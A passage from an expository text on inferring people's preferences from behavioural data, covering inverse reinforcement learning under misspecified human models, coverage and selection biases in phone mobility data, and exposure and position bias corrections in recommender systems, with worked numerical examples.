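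When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to separate people's preferences from their biases when inferring them from behaviour. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Their argument starts with any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour. A program that produces this pair needs only a few more lines to apply the planner to the reward function, obtain the policy, and build the indifferent planner that always returns it. Therefore

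complexity(indifferent planner, zero reward) ≤ complexity(any pair that fits) + a small constant

The same holds for the greedy pair. These empty explanations are always among the simplest available, or only a few lines of code longer. Turning a pair into its anti-rational version adds just two minus signs to the program, one for the planner and one for the reward function.

The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct pair has a one-character name. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that a short program in any reasonable language can express the few operations involved.

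They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the empty ones. This claim is easier to dispute, because if people's behaviour comes from goals and a flawed way of pursuing them, that account might also be the shortest description of the behaviour. A similar argument could be made about physics, where a list of everything that happens could replace the laws and starting conditions, yet physicists do well by preferring simpler theories.

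This objection is weaker against the anti-rational version, because the explanation that a commuter wants to arrive on time and chooses well is hardly simpler than the explanation that the commuter wants to be late and chooses badly. The case also differs from physics because, although either explanation can be used to predict the commuter's behaviour, someone who wants to help has to know what the commuter wants.

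Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that inferring people's preferences from their behaviour requires what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and take this as a sign that people share such assumptions.

### Learning biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to learn the planner from behaviour with only a few modest assumptions.

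They give an example of how assuming the wrong bias can cause harm. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student has underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. A program that attributed the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

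Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar situations, and they favour simple planners. This rules out planners that behave arbitrarily from one task to the next, but it still allows the anti-rational one. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

- The person is close to optimal.
- The observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

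They write that, with either addition, the impossibility result no longer obviously rules out the method, but they do not prove that the method will find the right reward function.

Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. If the rewards for some tasks are known, the program first fits the network to those tasks, then holds it fixed and infers the unknown rewards. Reddy and colleagues' method for inferring beliefs follows the same order. If no rewards are known, the program learns the planner and the rewards together and steers the planner towards optimal behaviour.

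The researchers tried this on simulated people who crossed small grids with various biases. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged risks, and some could see only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this worsened the results far more than learning the biases improved them. Networks that plan more accurately could make the gain larger than the loss. For the foreseeable future, Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what is already known about human biases.

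For everyday logs, satisfying the method's assumptions may be harder than building it. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so what a program learns from someone's driving may not apply to their shopping. Tasks with known rewards are also rare outside games and experiments. If the analyst instead assumes that people act close to optimally, the method will be least reliable for those with the strongest biases.

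### Which errors a model can absorb

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it helps to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023) worked this out for the three usual models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider an observer who has unlimited data but assumes the wrong choice rule, and apply two tests to the reward function the observer infers. The weaker test is whether the inferred and true reward functions make the same policies optimal, and the stronger is whether they rank all policies in the same order.

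| Assumed choice rule | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| The person always chooses the best action | None | None |
| Softmax, with each action valued by the best way to continue | Any behaviour in which the best action is the most common one in every situation | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum entropy, with each action valued by all the ways to continue | A wrong noise level, and others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong noise level |

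The softmax model in the middle row can identify the best option even when choices are quite biased, but it may rank the other options wrongly. Suppose a driver takes the best of three roads on 60 per cent of mornings, the second-best on 15 per cent, and the worst on 25 per cent because it has the clearest signs. The model identifies the best road but ranks the worst one second, so it would recommend the worst road if the best one closed.

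Even this tolerance doesn't cover procrastination. The person with the nine-day task waits on eight days, although working would be the best action on each of them. The softmax model will likewise infer the wrong preferences for someone who usually gives in to a temptation, however long the log is.

Skalse and Abate also found that all three models fail both tests if the analyst is wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions. A year later, they found that a small error of this kind could cause a large error in the result, though they had expected it to cause only a small one.

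### Large errors from small mistakes

For this second analysis, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how wrong a reward function is on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means it ranks all policies in the same order as the correct one. They proved that an analyst who assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which corresponds to two nearly unrelated reward functions. The same is true if the analyst is slightly wrong about what actions lead to.

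The cause is reward shaping, which is invisible in behaviour only at the right discount factor. Suppose that a driver avoids a certain street because driving through it costs them 1 unit. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 per step could explain this with a score of −981 for entering the street and +1,000 for leaving it on the next step:

−981 + 0.98 × 1,000 = −1

If the driver's real discount factor is 0.99, the same scores give

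−981 + 0.99 × 1,000 = +9

An app that used these scores with the driver's real discount factor would send the driver down the street. Researchers disagree widely about how fast people discount the future, so an error of 0.01 would be easy to make.

Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for small errors in the recorded behaviour itself, which any finite log will contain. Someone who takes a road on 50.1 per cent of mornings behaves almost exactly like someone who takes it on 49.9 per cent, but the two have opposite preferences. Confusing them would do little harm, since neither driver cares much. But Skalse and Abate's measure does not include the strength of preferences, so confusing the two counts as a serious error. They acknowledge that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

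Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They first proved that for tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof relies on an imaginary person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

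They then proved that, under certain conditions, the error stays within a limit:

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted choice probabilities are from the real ones. The constant c describes how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the weights. The main condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that an action cannot lose appeal and then regain it as a weight rises. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this condition fails.

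The limit shows that a better model of the person helps, but it can be too loose to be useful. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the error in the model is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference between the factors / [(1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor)]

With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the formula gives 400. An error that large would mean the model typically gave the person's actual choices a probability e⁴⁰⁰ times too small. The real error is probably far smaller, but the formula does not guarantee that.

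Their experiments give more reason for optimism. In small grids and in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues also used, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model. This held for simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning. The researchers also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early, and trained a program to imitate them. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred reward became more accurate.

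But an analyst of a log cannot move a model towards the truth in this way, because that would require knowing how people with each possible goal behave. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward weights, since two sets of tiny weights can be close together and still rank every policy in opposite orders. Their other objection is that the theory assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

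Much of the disagreement is about how flexible the reward function is. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the program had to infer a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it could not assign scores like −981 and +1,000. Skalse and Abate's worst cases depend on such scores being possible. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these cases, as long as the true reward function is still allowed. A route model with weights for minutes and dollars is therefore probably less fragile than one with a separate number for every turn. However, a short list of features may leave out something people care about.

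### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various known biases and found that some biases made preferences harder to infer while others made them easier to infer. According to Hong and colleagues, the paper showed that a program that knows the type of bias can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

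The nine-day task shows how this can happen. The table compares a rational person with a naive discounter whose k is 1.

| Value of the reward | Rational person | Naive discounter |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Never works | Never works |
| 1 to 2 | Works on the first day | Never works |
| 2 to 3 | Works on the first day | Works on the last day |
| Above 3 | Works on the first day | Works on the first day |

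If a rational person does the task, the observer learns only that the reward is worth more than 1, whereas if the discounter does it, the observer can also tell from the date whether the reward is worth more or less than 3. But the discounter's behaviour does not reveal whether a reward below 2 is worth the effort. Giles and Chan's newcomers were informative for a similar reason, since their mistakes depended on what they liked.

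The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model. An observer who assumed the discounter was rational would wrongly infer that every reward worth between 1 and 3 was worth less than 1. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, wrongly assuming the softmax rule made the program's inferences much worse than any of the biases did when the program knew about them. In one example, a person who can see only four steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further away. A program using the softmax model would infer that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one.

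Even an observer who knows exactly how people discount the future may still be unable to work out from their behaviour what they should do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally contains too little information to identify the policy that would be best for them.

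Choices made well in advance can supply some of the missing information. If the procrastinator had to commit to a date ten days before the task began, working on the first day would be worth 0.12 and working on the last day 0.07, so they would choose the first. A calendar or booking might record such a commitment. To treat it as the person's real preference, an analyst still has to assume that the earlier choice deserves more weight than the eight days of waiting that followed.

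## Whose behaviour is recorded, and how much of it?

A log can leave out people, occasions or whole parts of a person's life. A retired driver without a smartphone never appears in data from smartphone apps. A commuter who opens a navigation app only for unfamiliar journeys appears on a few days a month. A student's browser history shows that she spent her evenings on course notes, but not that she was working towards an exam. Collecting more data from the same source would not fill these gaps.

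### People who leave few records or none

To find out who is missing, researchers need a second source that covers everybody. In *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020) used election records to audit SafeGraph, a company whose data on visits to shops, schools and other places came from about 47 million American phones. Health officials relied on these data during the COVID-19 pandemic. North Carolina's voter files give each voter's age, usually their race, and whether they voted in person on election day, so the researchers could compare the phones SafeGraph detected at a polling place with the people who had voted there.

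They matched 539,607 voters in the 2018 general election to 558 polling places. Since people also visit community centres and fire stations for other reasons, the researchers subtracted the usual traffic:

coverage = (phones on election day − average of the day before and the day after) / voters

Coverage was lower at polling places where more of the voters were over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) or non-white (−0.11). These correlations are weak, but when the researchers repeated the calculation for 40 other weekdays, they found none as strongly negative. If the cause were that older people happened to vote in quieter buildings, the same pattern should have appeared on those days too.

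Coston and colleagues then imagined a health department that handed out masks in proportion to phone counts. The polling places with older and less white electorates would receive 13 per cent of the masks instead of the 21 per cent that their turnout justified. Those with younger and whiter electorates would receive 33 per cent instead of 25. The audit compares places rather than individuals, so it does not prove that an older voter was less likely to be in the data than a younger one at the same polling place. Smartphone ownership suggests as much, however. The researchers cite 2019 figures in which 96 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 owned a smartphone, but only 53 per cent of those over 65.

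SafeGraph had found no serious imbalance when it assigned each phone the average characteristics of its home neighbourhood and compared the national totals with the census. Coston and colleagues object that the residents who share their location may not resemble their neighbours. Checking age and race separately can also hide a gap. Non-white Americans are younger on average, so the better coverage of young people partly conceals the worse coverage of non-white people.

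People who appear in a log can differ greatly in how much data they contribute. In *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon*, den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara (2025) counted the GPS points that phone users in ten large American cities produced in April 2019. In New York, 20 per cent of the people produced about 60 per cent of the data. The heaviest producers there made fewer trips in Manhattan and more in Staten Island than the lightest producers did.

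If trips were as unevenly distributed as GPS points, a small group could determine a whole city's apparent preference. Suppose the 20 per cent of people who make 60 per cent of the trips choose a toll road 80 per cent of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40 per cent of the time. The toll road's share of trips is then 64 per cent, but the average person chooses it only 48 per cent of the time. An analyst should give each person equal weight to learn what people prefer, but count trips to forecast traffic.

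Corrections developed for one place may not work in another. In den Nijs and colleagues' models, neighbourhoods with many poor residents produced up to 14.5 per cent less data than the median neighbourhood in Phoenix, but at most 4.9 per cent less in San Jose. Neighbourhoods with many graduates produced up to 7 per cent less data in New York and up to 24.6 per cent more in San Antonio.

The gaps also depend on which apps supply the data. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) compared data from Facebook and from Veraset, a company that combines data from many apps, with the 2020 census in all 2,478 municipalities of Mexico. Facebook covered a far larger share of the population, and the share was about the same in small and large municipalities. Veraset's users were concentrated in larger, wealthier and better-connected places. A planner who used Veraset's data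 to learn what Mexican drivers want would mostly learn about drivers in those places.

Sometimes knowing the direction of the bias is enough. *Planning for isolation? (2026)*, a study of segregation in Brasília, used data that slightly over-represented richer neighbourhoods. It argues that this would lead it to understate its main result.

### Weighting, and when it fails

The usual correction is to give more weight to people from groups that the log under-represents. For example, if 80 per cent of the people in a log of choices between roads A and B are young, but the population is half young and half old, the old people in the log are given more weight.

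| Group | Share of the log | Share of the population | Weight | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 60% |
| Old | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 20% |

Each weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the log. The two estimates of A's popularity are

unweighted: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

weighted: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

Most people appear to prefer A before the log is weighted and B afterwards. The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because each old person now counts four times as much as each young one. By a standard approximation, 1,000 people weighted this way provide about as much information as 640 people sampled evenly.

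Weighting assumes that the old people in the log choose like the old people outside it. Suppose that half of the old people have no smartphone, and that 90 per cent of them choose A, perhaps because it is the road they have always used and no app has suggested another. Old people as a whole then choose A 55 per cent of the time, and A's true share of the population is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 55% = 57.5%

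The weighted estimate of 40 per cent is now further from the truth than the unweighted 52 per cent. No one could detect this from the log, because it doesn't include the people whose behaviour would contradict the estimate. *Complete Trip* (2026), which describes a large data set of American journeys, acknowledges that its weights cannot fully make up for the absence of people without smartphones.

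An outside survey can reveal part of the problem. Girardini, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses*, compared phone records from Phoenix, Boston and New York with the American Time Use Survey. They sorted people into 16 groups by age and income, and sorted their days into four broad patterns of activity. Each phone user's weight is then

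weight = (population / phone users) × (group's share of population / its share of phone users) × (pattern's share of the group in the survey / its share of the group in the phone data)

If 40 per cent of older people in the survey have a day that follows a certain pattern, but only 20 per cent of older phone users do, the last factor is 2.

With the new weights, the phone data were about 10 per cent closer to the survey than with no weights or with weights for age and income alone. Weighting for age and income alone therefore seems to have achieved very little. The new weights also changed some common measures considerably. They raised the estimated number of pre-pandemic encounters between people at businesses by 24 per cent in New York, though by only 2 per cent in Phoenix.

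About 90 per cent of the gap remained after the correction. Girardini and colleagues also had to guess each user's age and income from the neighbourhood where the phone was at night, an assumption that Coston and colleagues had criticised in SafeGraph's check. Two people with the same pattern of activity can want different things, so matching the survey's patterns does not ensure that the weighted log represents the population's preferences.

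### Occasions without a record

A log may have no record of a person for most of the time it covers. *Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys* (Sanchez, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) describes several causes of these gaps. Some apps collect locations only during particular activities, such as navigation, shopping or exercise. Phones may stop reporting their position when idle or low on battery, and buildings can block the signal.

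Such gaps distort inferred preferences when the reason a trip or other choice is recorded is related to the choice itself. Suppose a commuter makes 20 trips to work in a month and is running late on five of them. The commuter pays $2 to use the toll road when late and otherwise takes the free road, which is ten minutes slower. A navigation app records trips only when it is open, and the commuter opens it on four of the late trips and three of the others.

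| | Trips | Trips on the toll road | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the commuter did | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| What the app stored | 7 | 4 | 57% |

If each minute of travel counts as a loss of 0.2 units, as in the earlier toll example, the stored trips imply that the commuter values time at about $14 an hour, while all 20 trips together imply about $8 an hour. Weighting by age or income cannot correct the difference, because the same person made both kinds of trip. Weighting by the hour of the day would not help either, since all the trips were in the morning. To correct it, the analyst would have to know which mornings were rushed.

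The trips in the Google Maps study came from people who were using navigation, so they may have the same problem. Drivers also need navigation less on roads they know well, which are the roads where they have had the most time to form a preference.

Sanchez and colleagues tried to correct for occasions missing from phone records by comparing data from 1.8 million phones in 11 American cities with the American Time Use Survey. For each hour, income group and type of place, they multiplied the phone data by the ratio of time reported in the survey to time recorded by the phones. They used the adjusted data to measure how strongly restaurants, grocery shops and gyms were segregated by income.

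City averages changed little, by 0.003 for places to eat and 0.02 for gyms. Individual places could change much more. The score of one restaurant or café in Boston at noon rose from 0.55 to 0.73. The corrected figures may not always be better, because the survey had only 2,502 respondents in these cities, and at some hours nobody in a given income group reported visiting a gym. The comparison supports using phone data for broad averages, but gives much less support to conclusions about one place at one hour.

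### Snapshots and histories

A log that includes every person and occasion can still fail to show what individuals do if it does not link each person's records. Researchers call records of different people at different times repeated cross-sections. Steinhardt and Evans compare them with election polls. If a candidate's support rises by two points between two polls of different voters, two per cent of voters may have switched to the candidate, or six per cent may have switched to the candidate and four per cent away.

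The same uncertainty affects preferences. Suppose a traffic count shows that half of a town's drivers used a toll road on Monday, and that the same number used it on Tuesday. The same drivers may pay every day while the rest never do, or every driver may decide at random each morning. Panel data, which follow individual drivers across both days, would separate these cases, because about half of the drivers would switch if they were choosing at random and none would switch if their habits were fixed. The difference matters for a toll cut, which would have more effect on drivers who are close to indifferent.

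Snapshots are even less informative about plans. If 90 of 100 students are reading on a certain day and ten are sitting an exam, all of them may be following the same plan at different stages. But the snapshot would look the same if 90 liked reading and ten liked exams. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that demographic data could help separate these explanations, but doubt that it would be enough in general.

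A single day of data is also a limited guide to a person's habits. Girardini and colleagues followed phone users over two months and found that each person's most common pattern of activity accounted for a little over 70 per cent of their days on average. A day picked at random would therefore miss a typical person's most common pattern more than a quarter of the time, even with only four possible patterns.

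Some companies hold long histories of individuals, but those histories cover only part of life. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who goes online most days to read course notes and Wikipedia for a class. A log would probably include the reading, but is much less likely to include the exam, the pass mark and the internship that followed. A program given only the reading might infer that the student loves the subject and keep recommending articles about it after the exam.

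A location log might show that a student spent three hours in an examination hall, but not the months of reading that led there. An analyst who had records of both could see much more of the student's plan, but would still have to guess how the student felt about it. Steinhardt and Evans add that many people have little access to computers, and that behaviour on a computer may reveal little about preferences for physical activities. For example, even a browser history covering 20 years could miss someone's love of swimming.

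### How averaging can invent a preference

When an analyst fits one reward function to many people, the result may describe none of them. Suppose half of a town's drivers prefer a fast motorway, the other half prefer a scenic coast road, and all of them take their preferred road on 90 per cent of their trips. The pooled log is split evenly between the roads, so the fitted function describes a driver with no preference between them.

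The error is easier to see with a third road. Suppose a valley road is exactly between the other two in both time and scenery, and each driver now always takes their favourite road.

| Road | Minutes | Scenery score | Actual share | Share in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 20 | 0 | 50% | 33% |
| Valley road | 30 | 5 | 0% | 33% |
| Coast road | 40 | 10 | 50% | 33% |

The average trip in the log takes 30 minutes and has a scenery score of 5. A model that gives no weight to either feature spreads its trips evenly over the three roads, which produces the same averages. Maximum-entropy fitting stops when the averages match, so it would accept this model. A city that relied on the model might widen the valley road for traffic that does not exist.

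The remedy is to let the weights differ from person to person. Fitting a separate model for each driver requires many trips per person, so Tran and colleagues recommend a model that shares information across travellers but still allows for individual differences. In a typical model of this kind, a driver with two recorded trips gets weights close to the average for similar drivers, while a driver with 200 trips gets weights based mostly on their own choices.

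This remedy depends on knowing which choices came from the same person. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines anonymous choices between two options, in which people have to pick one even if they have no strict preference. It shows that no statistical method can use such data to distinguish people who find the options impossible to compare from people who firmly disagree with one another. Researchers would need to collect different data, for example by letting people decline to choose.

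### What cleaning removes

Before fitting a model, researchers usually delete records that look wrong. The Pittsburgh taxi study and the Google Maps study both removed some trips because they contained loops, for example. A loop may be a GPS error, but it may also be a search for parking or a drive taken for pleasure.

Deleting such trips can change the estimated preferences considerably. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 trips used a 20-minute road and 27 used a 25-minute one, which gave a penalty of 0.2 units for each extra minute. Suppose that 20 of the slower trips included a stretch beside the river, and that the cleaning program deleted them as odd. The log then has 73 fast trips and seven slow ones, so

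penalty per minute = ln(73/7) / 5 ≈ 0.47

After the cleaning, the drivers seem to dislike delay more than twice as much. The cleaned data would also look more orderly, and a model would probably predict the remaining trips more accurately. Testing the model on held-out trips would not reveal the error if the researchers had cleaned those trips in the same way.

Cleaning the data can also remove people. Den Nijs and colleagues note that researchers commonly drop users with few data points. Since poorer neighbourhoods tend to produce less data, this probably removes more of their residents. Girardini and colleagues gave no weight to people whose day did not clearly match any pattern in the survey. They found that these records mostly reflected poor traces or wrongly identified homes, workplaces and other destinations. But a program that infers people's homes from where their phones are at night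 is likely to make such mistakes about night workers, whose days really are unusual.

Keeping every record can also mislead, because a GPS error can look like a preference for side streets. A researcher can instead report the results with and without the deleted trips. If the penalty is 0.2 in one case and 0.47 in the other, the conclusion depends on what those 20 trips were for. Asking a few of the drivers may settle that better than collecting many more records.

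### Linked histories and privacy

Many of these remedies require linking more information to each person, such as their age, other trips, web searches or survey answers. Tran and colleagues warn that linked records of movement make people very easy to identify. Removing names offers limited protection, because the combination of places a person visits may be unique.

Suppose a log shows that a phone's owner lives in a particular neighbourhood of 1,000 people, in a city of a million. If one in 200 of those neighbours works in the same district as the owner, five candidates remain. If one in five of those also stops at a particular school in the morning, only one is left. An analyst needs the school stop to understand why the owner avoids a toll road, but combined with the home and work locations, it also identifies the owner.

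Companies often release totals instead of complete individual histories. SafeGraph gave researchers the number of visits to each place in each hour. This protects individuals better, but totals for a school and an office do not show whether the same people went from one to the other. Totals also make audits harder. Because SafeGraph provided totals, Coston and colleagues could not test whether the data missed older individuals rather than places that older people visit.

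Another way to protect privacy is to add random errors to the totals. An error of about ten visits changes a count of 1,000 by 1 per cent and a count of 20 by 50 per cent. Counts for small groups therefore lose the most accuracy, and these may include groups that phones already record poorly. Tran and colleagues ask researchers to report how privacy protection affects accuracy, including for particular groups.

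Logs are an especially poor source on how much people value privacy. The people who care most about it can refuse to share their location, which also removes the rest of their behaviour from the data. Giving more weight to neighbours who do share their data would not recover the views of those who refused.

Researchers can reduce the conflict by collecting detailed histories from a small group of volunteers and combining them with anonymous totals for everyone else. Tran and colleagues explain that separate sources can inform a shared model of the population without anyone matching each person's records across them. The volunteers could explain their detours and record their exams, while the totals would show how many people travel where. But people who agree to detailed tracking may differ from those who decline, and the totals can correct for that only where the difference affects the number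 of trips to each place.

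## What if the logging system influenced the choice?

A navigation app suggests routes and also records which ones people drive. Suppose it suggests the ring road to 100 drivers who could also go through the town centre. Sixty of them follow whatever the app suggests. The other 40 choose for themselves, and ten of them take the ring road. The log then shows 70 per cent of drivers on the ring road, although only 25 per cent of those who chose for themselves wanted it.

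A model that leaves out the suggestion will get the preference backwards. From the odds of 70 to 30, it will estimate that the ring road is better by ln(70/30), or 0.85 units, which is equivalent to about four minutes of driving at the earlier rate of 0.2 units a minute. The odds among drivers who chose freely are 10 to 30, which makes the ring road worse by 1.1 units, or five and a half minutes.

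The figure of 25 per cent may not apply to everyone either. The 60 followers might have no strong view, trust the app to know about traffic, or like the ring road anyway. The share of all drivers who want the ring road could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if none of the followers would have chosen it unprompted, to 70 per cent, if all of them would.

The trips in the Google Maps study came from people using the app's navigation. Specialists with at least five years' experience curating routing databases cleaned the data, but Barnes and colleagues describe no correction for the routes the app had suggested.

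However, drivers did not always follow the app's suggestions. The researchers rejected a simpler system that would only re-rank the five or so routes that Google's routing service returns for a trip, partly because the route a driver took was often not among them. In Nottingham, drivers went through the open gate although the app sent them on a detour. Such trips are stronger evidence of a preference than trips along the suggested route, because the driver had to depart from the default. The study does not measure how often drivers followed the app's advice, so it does not show how much the advice affected the learned rewards.

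### Exposure and position

Similar problems affect recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or articles that a website displays. People's clicks depend partly on exposure, meaning whether and how prominently the system showed them an option. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018), a study of search on eBay, distinguishes the fact that people can click only on items the site shows them from position bias, which is their tendency to click more on items near the top of a list.

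An analyst might try to avoid position bias by counting only the cases in which someone skips one search result and clicks on another below it. According to *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016), these comparisons are accurate, but they always favour the result lower on the screen. A program trained on them therefore tends to reverse the list.

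### Dividing by the chance of being shown

A better correction is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the chance that the system showed an item, and each click counts for one divided by that chance:

estimated click rate = (1 / number of visits) × Σ 1 / P(shown)

where the sum covers all the clicks on the item. Suppose a site shows one item on each of 1,000 visits.

| Item | Times shown | Clicks | Chance of being shown | Clicks divided by chance | Estimated click rate |
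|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 0.9 | 100 | 10% |
| B | 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 200 | 20% |

Item A has more clicks, but people who see B are twice as likely to click. The formula works because an item's clicks per visit equal, on average, its chance of appearing multiplied by its click rate when it appears. Dividing clicks per visit by the chance of appearing therefore estimates that click rate.

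When the chance is the same on every visit, this is just the number of clicks per showing. Weighting is more useful when the chance differs between people. Suppose half of the visits come from fans of B's genre, and the site shows B on 18 per cent of their visits but only 2 per cent of the others. Fans then see B 90 times and other people see it ten times. If all 20 clicks come from fans, the weighted total is 20/0.18, or 111, and the estimated click rate across all visitors is 11 per cent. B looked twice as good as A largely because the site had shown it to people who were likely to enjoy it.

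The method works only if every option has some chance of appearing for every kind of person and the analyst knows that chance. If the site never showed B to people outside the fan group, no weighting could reveal how they would respond to it. Many systems always display the item with the highest score, so the other items have no chance of appearing. The chances are easy to know when the site picks items at random with recorded probabilities, but harder to know when people find items for themselves, since a friend's recommendation may have led someone to a film without leaving any trace in the log.

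Even a correct weighted estimate describes what people do when the system shows them an option, which may differ from what they want. If the navigation app suggested the ring road on a random half of days, 70 per cent of drivers would still take it on those days, and the weighted estimate would still be 70 per cent. Weighting corrects for how often the app made the suggestion but not for how readily people follow it.

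### Films, songs and scientific articles

Survey statisticians had weighted people by their chance of being in a sample long before recommender systems existed. Two papers from 2016 did much to establish the method for clicks and ratings. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) compared showing someone a film to giving a patient a drug. In both cases, the researcher sees the result of the treatment the person received and has to estimate the results of the others.

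The researchers first tested the method on film ratings from 944 people, using a model to fill in the missing ratings so that they had a complete set. They then revealed about 5 per cent of the ratings, making high ones more likely to appear because people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. The table shows how well the revealed ratings could be used to measure the errors in two sets of predictions. One set gave five stars to some one-star films, and the other gave five stars to the same number of four-star films.

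| Predictions | True average error, in stars | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake one star for five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Mistake four stars for five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted estimate scores the worse predictions as better, because one-star ratings hardly ever appear in the visible data. The weighted estimate is almost exact, but here the researchers had themselves set the chances of each rating appearing.

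They also used real ratings of songs on Yahoo. The training data contained songs that people had chosen to rate, and the test data contained songs that the researchers had picked at random. Weighting reduced the average error from 1.15 stars to 0.81. In a similar test, 290 people shopped for coats in an online shop that the researchers had built, and the error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86. For the songs, the researchers used about 2,700 of the randomly chosen ratings to estimate the chances, so the method still needed some random data.

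Joachims and colleagues applied the same idea to position bias. They assume that

P(click) = P(the person looks at that position) × P(click, if the person looks)

To estimate the first factor, they ran a seven-day experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. Before showing the results, the program swapped the top article with one from a random position among the first 21. Suppose people click on the same article 30 per cent of the time when it is at the top and 6 per cent when it is in fifth place. People then look at fifth place a fifth as often as the top, so a click there should count five times as much.

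The researchers trained one program on weighted clicks and another on unweighted clicks, then mixed their results in the same lists and recorded which program's results got more clicks in each search. The weighted program won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102. In simulations, more clicks hardly improved the unweighted program, while the weighted program kept improving and came close to one trained on complete human judgements.

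### Disputes over the correction

Many companies now use a related approach called a two-tower model. One neural network estimates how appealing a result is, another estimates the effect of its position, and the model adds the two:

log-odds of a click = effect of position + appeal of result

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) investigates a finding that as a company's existing ranking gets better, new models of this kind trained on the clicks it collects get worse.

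Part of the explanation is that a good ranking keeps each result in the same position. Suppose result X always comes first and gets clicked 50 per cent of the time, while result Y always comes second and gets clicked 27 per cent of the time. The log-odds of a click are 0 for X and about −1 for Y. X and Y might be equally appealing, and second place lowers the log-odds by 1. Position might have no effect, and Y is less appealing by 1. Or Y might be more appealing by 1, and second place lowers the log-odds by 2. All three explanations fit the log equally well, however long it is.

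Swapping the two results would show which explanation is right. If Y gets clicks 73 per cent of the time at the top, it is the third. Hager and colleagues show that not every result has to move, as long as one appears in both first and second place, another in both second and third, and so on down the list. Results with similar features can also stand in for each other, provided the features capture what makes people click.

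This does not explain why the models get worse gradually, since swaps either link all the positions or they do not. Hager and colleagues find that the existing ranking causes bias only if the model describes people's behaviour incorrectly. The ranking can then amplify the model's errors, particularly when they are larger at some positions than at others. The researchers propose an extra weighting that reduces the problem, though they tested it only in simulations.

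*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) objects that existing corrections ignore differences between people by implicitly assuming an "average" user. Suppose that patient people look at fifth place half of the time and hurried people look at it 10 per cent of the time. If the two groups are equally common, the average is 30 per cent, so a correction based on it would count each click there 3.3 times. A patient person's click should count twice and a hurried person's ten times, so the resulting ranking would mostly reflect what patient people like. Researchers are also trying to express how uncertain such corrections are. For example, *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) estimates distributions for relevance and bias.

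### The price in noise

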